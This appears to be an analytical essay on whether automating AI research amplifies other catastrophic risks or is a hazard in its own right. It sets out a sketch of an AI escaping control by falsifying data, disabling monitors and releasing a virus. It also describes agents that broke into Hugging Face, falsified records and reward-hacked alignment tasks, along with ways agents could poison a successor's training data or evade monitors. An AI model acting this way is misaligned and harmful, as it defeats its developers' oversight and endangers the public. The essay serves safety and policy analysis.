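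If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of software progress imply, the second takes about 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take roughly 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The claim that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half comes from this calculation. The year and a half begins at full automation, which no company has reached, and the calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

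The estimates of r are also rough. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would gradually fade. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting people who published papers. Their data also come from years in which companies were adding computing power very quickly, and some of the progress they credited to better ideas may have depended on that growth, which would make the true r lower. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why it might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

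An average λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the workforce would more than double progress. Ord says the usual assumption is that λ is at most 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep the ratio r at about 1.39, the same calculation gives 23 months instead of 17. So the result is not very sensitive to λ alone, though it is extremely sensitive to whether r is above 1.

### Chips and waiting times

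AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If a company suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). If σ is high, a company that is short of chips can compensate by having its researchers choose experiments more carefully. If σ is near zero, extra researchers do not help once there are enough to use all the chips.

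In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so progress could plausibly accelerate without more chips. When they accounted for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, labour could barely substitute for computing power (σ, the elasticity of substitution, was about zero), and extra labour alone might not be enough for explosive progress. They caution that their data on research computing and wages are limited.

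Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will behave, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether these predictions will be good enough as the largest runs keep growing. More efficient algorithms might not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same proportion.

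Theoretical models can easily leave out this problem. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Those shortages could still occur even if the conditions were met.

An AI system must exist before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. In the simplest equations, an r above 1 makes capability reach infinity by a definite date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if every generation takes at least some minimum time, however much each one improves on the last.

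Some rounds of improvement can take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software around a model. Designing better initial training takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord thinks the short rounds would soon run out of improvements without progress in the long ones. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened each round, then continue at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually level off.

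This does little to reassure someone who holds the amplifier view. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become literally infinite. A long period of fast, steady progress would be enough to outpace vaccine production.

### Has the acceleration begun?

The calculation by Chan and colleagues describes what might happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems are already useful enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and we can try to measure today whether AI systems are useful enough to produce it.

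Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1. The first relates growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because each has roughly tripled every year. The second relates AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, and they put it at about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The third is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on this index. It must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

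To reach the threshold, each one-point increase in a model's score must make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI made programmers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

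Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In another survey, by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

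Anthropic said in August that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. This is a more direct measurement, though it comes from the company itself. It rules out a dramatic acceleration at Anthropic so far, but not a smaller one. In the example with a 12-month defence, even AI progress at 1.8 times the old pace would leave people exposed for two months. However, AI progress may speed up less than research does, as long as it also depends on chips.

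In a METR study from August 2025, before most of this happened, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8%.

Even a real acceleration might be uneven across fields. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on slow and costly experiments. This is a problem for the view that automated AI research amplifies other risks, because defences lag most in biology. AI progress may speed up most in computer security, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. The most frightening scenario, in which biological capabilities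 outpace physical defences, would require a broader acceleration. That could still happen if advances in one field spilled over into others, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

### If progress does not accelerate

Even if r is below 1, or a shortage of chips prevents an explosion, automation could still speed up AI progress by some fixed multiple. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year and introduce many of the dangers, even if the pace never increased again. With r below 1, the arrival of millions of AI researchers could also raise the pace at once, before it gradually slowed as ideas became harder to find.

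*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a "technology explosion" would be enough to create most of the challenges it discusses, even without explosive industrial growth. This argument still requires technology in general to advance much faster. If the pace stays the same, it does not support the view that automating AI research amplifies other risks.

Automation may raise other risks through speed even if the pace of AI progress stays the same. Ord's measure of a risk factor compares a world that has the factor with one that does not, and a steady pace may itself depend on automation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, research effort has had to triple every year to sustain recent progress, and no company can keep tripling its staff. If AI labour fills the gap once hiring slows, progress without automation would have been slower and the warnings longer. At today's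 pace, with 18 months of warning, a defence that takes 24 months would leave people exposed for six months. At half that pace, the warning would be 36 months and the defence would be ready a year early.

Automation may also shorten the warning people get of dangerous capabilities, by giving companies a reason to keep their best models private. In 12 of the transcripts that Field and colleagues collected, participants said that releasing a model capable of AI research could help a developer's competitors. In ten, they mentioned that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. If a company uses such a model privately for nine months, outsiders may learn of a dangerous capability nine months later, even if research has not sped up. Criminals would also have to wait for the model, so the risk of them misusing it might be no higher than before. Secrecy would not protect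 the public from a government or company that misused its own private system.

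## Does automated AI research have its own route to catastrophe?

The hazard view does not depend on AI progress speeding up. A company could lose control of its AI systems at today's pace if nobody there could still tell what its research agents were building.

The route to catastrophe begins when a company hands most of its research to AI systems, and they produce more work than people can review. One of the systems is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it influences the training of its successor. This misalignment then persists or grows in later models until people can no longer correct it.

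The first step is well under way. If each of the other four had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be 41%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who differ moderately about each step can disagree widely about the danger.

### Handing over the work

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of 20 experts, predicts that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to agents. It considers most of the work automated if giving up the agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would.

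Anthropic may be close to meeting this test. A company whose research goes twice as fast with AI would lose half its output if it stopped using AI. Anthropic doubts that its research has doubled in speed, but its staff estimate a fourfold gain, which would put it well past that threshold.

A company can delegate research work to AI agents without delegating the decisions. Agents could write all its code while people chose the training data and ran the safety tests, and people do still choose most research directions. But the attention these decisions need is hard to sustain, and a researcher may go on approving every change after she has stopped reading them. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that people who watch a competent machine tend to stop double-checking after the first few good results, a pattern psychologists documented long ago in other kinds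 of automation.

### More than anyone can read

Lermen argues that automated AI research carries risks that differ in kind from those of human research. He gives three reasons: humans will be unable to oversee its output effectively, the improvements it produces will feed back into the research, and it will help capabilities work more than safety work. The first reason, which he supports with an estimate, is central to the view that automated AI research is a hazard in itself.

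He imagines 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. Together they produce about 860 billion tokens a day, which he rounds to a trillion. He compares this with 1,000 people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. They read 600 million words a week, an average of about 86 million a day. If we treat a token as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

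Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grew at the same rate and the number of readers stayed the same, after four years the agents would write more than a million times as much as people could read.

Several of Lermen's assumptions favor a high estimate of the agents' output. He takes their speed from Nvidia's announced result for one openly available model on its Blackwell chips, and a more capable model might run more slowly. He also assumes that when one agent is waiting for a result, another uses its computing power, and that enough computing power remains for everybody's experiments. At Anthropic, as we saw, interactive agents spend most of their session time waiting for people. But even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the agents would still write a hundred times more than the people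 could read.

A more serious weakness is that overseeing research does not require reading all of it. The head of a laboratory looks at her staff's results and asks about the ones that seem odd, without reading every note. Much of what agents write is also reasoning about ideas that failed.

We can allow for this by counting work instead of words. Chan and colleagues counted a day of research work as about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, Lermen's agents would do about 1.7 million researcher-days of work every day. Each of the 1,000 reviewers would have about 12 seconds to assess each researcher-day, which is too little time to read even a summary properly.

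Reviewers could check a random sample instead. If 1% of the agents' work contained a fault that reviewers could recognise, reading 300 pieces would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If only one piece in a million contained the fault, they would need to read about three million for the same chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching common faults than rare sabotage.

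The other option is to have AI systems do most of the reading. Monitors that use little compute could scan everything and pass doubtful cases to better monitors, which would pass the worst to people. Many such schemes rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Lermen accepts that this is a real opportunity, since reasoning is easier to inspect than a finished result. But models do not always write down the reasoning that matters, and some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

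An agent with no harmful aim might adopt such a design for the next model simply because it was more efficient. People would then lose their best view of that model's reasoning. Monitors also have to be trustworthy, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem.

So the second step is plausible at the scale Lermen imagines, but not inevitable. Good monitors would prevent it, and so would limiting the number of agents to what a company's staff could supervise.

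### How a flaw could reach the next model

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways a misaligned research agent could affect later systems. It could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the synthetic data that a company uses to train them. It could falsify a safety experiment, or put bugs in the code to delay one. If its job was to grade another model's behaviour, it could fail to report what it found.

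Agents might also work outside the official project. If they had access to a company's computers, they could start an unauthorised training run, use computing power meant for experiments to study how to evade the monitors, or copy their own software to other machines. Clymer and colleagues add that agents might compromise the servers so thoroughly that staff no longer knew what code was running on them.

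A human might be behind the sabotage. Clymer and colleagues mention rogue employees, and Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took over an agent could use it to influence future systems in ways that are hard to notice.

There is good evidence that agents have the access, and some evidence that training data can carry more than it appears to. Lermen cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on a frontier model's answers about chemistry. The open models became better at dangerous chemistry even though safeguards had filtered those answers. But this was a transfer of ability, and the hazard view depends on a transfer of aims or habits.

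The evidence that a research agent would try to do this is weaker. Neither Lermen nor Clymer and colleagues report a case in which an agent deliberately changed its successor's goals. But a flaw could also spread without sabotage. An agent that has learned to cheat on tests might write tests that are easy to cheat on, and a successor trained on them would learn to cheat too.

Each new model also gives people another chance to find the flaw. If they had a 50% chance of catching it in each generation, it would survive ten generations about 0.1% of the time, compared with 35% if they had a 10% chance. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the checks are independent. A test that missed a flaw once will probably miss it again, and by the fifth or sixth generation the agents may be writing the tests. One reliable check that the agents could not influence would do more to stop the flaw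 than many checks that they could influence.

Another problem with testing is that models can often recognise a test. Lermen reports that in about 1% of transcripts, Anthropic's Mythos Preview mentioned that it was being tested, but when Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of this awareness in 29%. Suppressing the awareness modestly increased the model's misbehaviour, so ordinary tests had probably made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. It is mildly encouraging that Anthropic could detect awareness the model had not written down.

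### When people can no longer correct it

Developers who train a bad model can normally recover by retraining it, going back to an earlier version, or stopping. Lermen calls it an "unrecoverable alignment failure" when a misaligned system is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so that none of these remedies works.

He sketches how this might happen. The system feeds its developers false data and disables their monitoring, so they think progress is slower and safety better than they really are. It then acquires money and rents computers elsewhere, so closing one data centre no longer stops it. Next it breaks into rival laboratories and slows them down. Finally, it uses robots to maintain its data centres and power supply, and releases an engineered virus that leaves people less able to organise a shutdown.

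Lermen says that AI systems have already done each step of the story in isolation, up to the point where the system has rented its own computers. But copying itself to another machine in a controlled test is much easier for a model than staying hidden for months while it earns money and pays its bills. The later stages need cyberattacks on whole data centres and a robotics industry that does not exist yet, as he acknowledges.

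This is the most speculative part of the hazard view, but also where simple precautions could help most. Examples are an off switch that no AI system can reach and copies of older models stored where no agent can alter them. These precautions would work only if someone realised in time that they were needed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Advocates of the hazard view often cite the case, which is unusually well documented. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give theirs in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

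OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

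On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. They divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

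Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without using the intended flaws. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained this way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. But OpenAI's version did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

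OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised that staff did not need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

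This was a failure of oversight, though it differed somewhat from the one Lermen describes. People saw important evidence and did not understand what it meant. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

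The investigation afterwards is better evidence that there can be too much for people to read. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Its agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. The researchers found no case of deliberate deception but said they could not rule it out.

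In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of what they had done. All the examples the researchers found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But a method that hides actions from a scoring program might hide them from a human reviewer too.

OpenAI also found that the main model had acquired a flaw during training. In a training run that contributed to the model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common, and the training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose. This shows that a company can train unwanted behaviour into a model without realising it, but not that one model passed the behaviour to another. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the model might eventually have influenced OpenAI's products,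 for example by generating training data.

The incident also did not reach the last step. OpenAI acted late, but it could still correct the problem. It stopped the evaluation runs, locked away the research model and delayed other training.

The agents were also the subjects of the research, and nobody had asked them to design a model or prepare its training data. They were working on hacking tasks with weakened safeguards. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its public product could reduce the tendency to attack its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Agents doing ordinary research might therefore behave much better, but they would already have legitimate access to many of the systems these agents had to break into.

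The incident makes the hazard view more credible because it shows that agents inside a laboratory can organise themselves and get past the laboratory's controls without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if a company put it in charge of developing its successor.

### Is this simply loss of control?

Even if every step happened as described, the catastrophe would be loss of control, which is already on most lists of AI hazards. A critic can accept every step and still argue that automated research is only a setting in which that hazard arises.

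Existing classifications mostly support the critic. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including a sudden and a gradual loss of control, but automated research is not one of the six. In the pathway for sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, and dangerous levels of automated research are a reason to halt development before such a system exists. Chan and colleagues also treat weaker oversight as something that raises the risk of losing control, which fits the description of a risk factor.

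One reply is that the route does not require an intelligence explosion. Clymer and colleagues separate the risks of automating research from those of rapid improvement, which they say may never happen. Another reply is that the route does not require a public release, because a company could lose control of a system that no customer had used.

Both replies are correct, but neither shows that automated research is a separate hazard. The Hugging Face incident involved no intelligence explosion, and the model mainly responsible had not been released. But the agents were not doing AI research, and any sufficiently capable model running inside a company might escape, whatever it is used for.

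Automated AI research creates a distinct route to losing control because a system with research access can influence its successors. An agent that books flights might escape from its operator, but it has no role in training the next model. A research agent could alter that model's training data and weaken the tests that would reveal the change, and shutting down the agent would not undo either.

An AI's influence over its successors also needs different precautions. Better isolation of agents might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it would not stop an agent from corrupting data it had permission to edit. People could prevent that by independently checking the successor's training data. Since people can reduce this risk separately, it meets the earlier standard for a row of its own.

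The critic can still put that row under the heading "loss of control". Similarly, if a virus escapes from a laboratory, we call the result a pandemic, just as we would if it had come from a bat. But we have separate rules for laboratories because their work can start a pandemic in a way that needs its own precautions. Under the critic's classification, automated research doesn't lead to a new kind of catastrophe, but the useful part of the hazard view still holds, which is that this research can start a catastrophe in a way that needs its own precautions.

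### Would human researchers carry the same risk?

A laboratory staffed entirely by people could also train a misaligned model. Its researchers might misread a test, hide a bad result or sabotage a rival's project. The risk due to automation is only what it adds to this baseline.

Automating AI research could even reduce some of the risk. A research agent does not get tired, and a company can keep a complete record of the agent's work, which it could never do for an employee. But that advantage has limits. In the Hugging Face case, the record was too long to read and partly false.

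One way automation is worse is that the agents may all share a flaw. Human employees have different loyalties, so anyone planning sabotage risks approaching a colleague who will report it, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all respond to a situation in much the same way. METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, and found that more than 90% joined in.

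One agent that declined to take part called the activity "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But in OpenAI's examples, the agents objected in their own reasoning or to other agents, not to staff. A human employee who discovered hundreds of colleagues breaking into another company could have told someone outside the group.

Models also already have some influence over their successors. Companies run by people use them to write training data and to grade other models, so a flaw could pass from one generation to the next today. Full automation would enlarge that risk because people would check less of the process.

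Lermen's claim that the risks differ in kind is too strong if it rests on volume alone, because any large company produces more work than one person can read. It copes because somebody understood each piece when it was done, and a suspicious manager can ask that person about it. If agents do the work, there may be parts of a model that no person has ever understood. A company whose staff had also lost their research skills could not restore oversight just by telling them to read more carefully.

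## Could automating AI research lower risk?

By Ord's comparison, automated AI research is a security factor if catastrophe is less likely with it than without it.

Faster research would produce more capable AI systems sooner, and people could use them to repair software or design vaccines and drugs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI systems might forecast when dangerous biological or chemical capabilities will arrive. But attackers could use many of the same systems, so the effect on safety depends on whether defences develop faster than threats.

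Developers could also assign research agents to safety work, such as building better safeguards against misuse, monitors for other agents, or alignment methods. Alignment research is less obviously useful to an attacker, and two sets of experiments suggest that agents can already do some of it.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will outperform the weak one.

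In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is the student's performance when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the score is 0.75.

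In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. People had given each agent a vague starting direction. Without one, the agents settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

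The agents' best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls the method used in that test the most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method might have done better.

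The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used that instead of the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging, or worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

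### Ten flaws in small models

In August, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tried a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain a small open model, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and get a score.

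The score combined three to five public tests of the failure. It measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. Results for the other seven failures fell between 26% and 96%.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a further test that the agents had never seen, so these gains did not come just from learning the tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually still worked when another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. However, when agents worked with only one test, their methods did not generalise.

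The retrained models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, according to an appendix to the web version. Chen and colleagues used a check to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they say only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

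Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could improve their ideas after seeing how they scored and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, we would still expect the highest score to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to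 beat. The participants may also not have been the strongest people in the field. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same feedback and number of attempts.

An agent still cost only about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

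In another experiment, an AI system helped align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve on, and covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

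### The part of safety research without a score

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability research has tests that a computer can score, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct, and a model cannot fake a high level of skill. Alignment research mostly lacks such tests. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define precisely enough to score, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Some alignment questions are also conceptual, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

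The experiments show he is only partly right, because researchers can measure quite a lot of bad behaviour and agents can reduce it cheaply. But both teams chose their problems because they were measurable. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" and says that most alignment problems are much less neat.

Catching an AI system that cheats on a task lasting several days may take many long runs, while the agents in the August study could test a new idea about every half hour. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Researchers also cannot write a test for a failure that nobody has thought of. *ReSI* (2026) applies a loop of repeated self-improvement to safety and checks each update against a fixed standard. It observes that earlier self-improvement loops mainly improved coding and research performance.

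Automating part of alignment research could still help by freeing people to work on the rest. But alignment research could fall behind capability research if less of it can be automated. Suppose agents could instantly do half of alignment research and 90% of capability research. By Amdahl's law, alignment research would go twice as fast and capability research ten times as fast.

Wen and colleagues also hope that agents will find a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision. People could then train agents on research that is hard to judge, despite unreliable human feedback. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that a general solution is some way off.

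Capability tests can mislead too. Chan and colleagues point out that models that do well on them do not always make people more productive. But customers will soon tell a company if its model is less capable than it seemed, whereas the first clear evidence that a model is less safe than it seemed could be a disaster.

This lack of safe feedback is central to an argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper argues that even if each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next is safe, and no agent is secretly working against them, the judgement could still be badly wrong. Training agents to produce research that people approve of removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For instance,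 an agent might put the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

Even sound results can be hard to combine. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if one shared blind spot causes all the mistakes. Research by copies of the same model is especially likely to have shared blind spots.

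Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also has undetected errors, and they do not estimate how much worse automated research would be. Their argument still shows that automated safety research could raise risk if its results led a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

### Which way the balance falls

The net effect of automation depends partly on how developers divide the work. Suppose a company has 90 people in capability research and 10 in safety research. It adds agents that could do as much capability research as 900 people, but each agent is only a fifth as useful in safety research because much of that work is hard to score.

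| Share of agents on safety | Safety research effort | Capability research effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 11 times as much |
| 10% | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 36% | 7.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 6 times |

Automated research agents could plausibly raise or lower total risk, depending on where a company puts them. Suppose a hypothetical company divides its agents between capability and safety research in the same proportions as its people. Capability research then grows much faster than safety research. To keep the two growing together, the company must put more than a third of its agents on safety. These invented numbers measure effort, not progress. Faster capability research would also leave less time to prepare defences that depend on factories and clinics, however many agents worked on alignment.

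Competition gives companies a reason to favour capability research, since customers pay for what a model can do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage more safety research with tax incentives, reserved computing power, prizes, or advance commitments to buy useful results.

Automated research could lower total risk and still be a hazard, just as the dam above the town might prevent more floods than it causes but could still burst. In the earlier invented example, the total risk without automation was 8.8%. Suppose that automation lowered the risk of a pandemic from 3% to 2%, of a cyberattack from 1% to 0.5%, and of ordinary loss of control from 5% to 2%, while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 6.4%. People would be right to want the automation and to work on reducing the 2% risk it adds.

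The amplifier view changes more, because if automation lowers other risks overall, it doesn't amplify them. Lermen's asymmetry is a good reason to expect automation to raise those risks at present, but developers and governments could change that.

### Exempting safety research

A rule that treated all automated AI research as a hazard could hold back the protective work. For example, a rule requiring a person to review every training run that an agent designed would have covered all 1,601 methods in the August study. Most of these involved small models that posed little danger, and the study was practical only because agents could try so many ideas cheaply.

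A rule could exempt safety research, or give it easier terms, but it would be hard to decide what counts as safety research. Chen and colleagues' agents worked to raise whatever score they received, so a company could use much the same system to raise scores on capability tests. Weak-to-strong supervision is a way to improve a model's performance when good labels are scarce, which would interest a company with no concern for safety. Companies would also have an incentive to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

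An exemption based on purpose could be dangerous even if every company described its work honestly. When Sonnet 5 wrote alignment data for Opus 4.8, it was doing safety research, but it was also shaping the training of a more capable system, which is how a flaw could spread according to the hazard view. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, including eight in which agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

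A better exemption would depend on what the agents' work could affect. Experiments on small models that nobody will release or use for further research could go ahead with little review. Training data for a company's next model would need checking even if it was meant only to make that model safer.

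## Can it be an amplifier at one stage and a hazard at another?

The two views are compatible if automated AI research begins as an amplifier and becomes a hazard once there is enough of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for the company's own models, appears to draw such a line. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and applies them to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning a model's ability to accelerate AI research.

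### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as those with a real chance of creating a "qualitatively new threat vector" without precedent. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says more plainly that High capabilities could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical ones could "introduce unprecedented new pathways".

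A new pathway to harm can still lead through an old hazard, so this distinction is similar to the one between an amplifier and a hazard, but not the same. In biology, a model is High if it can help a novice make a known weapon, and one way for it to be Critical is to help an expert develop a dangerous new one. The new pathogen would have no precedent, but the result would still be a pandemic, which is already a widely recognized hazard.

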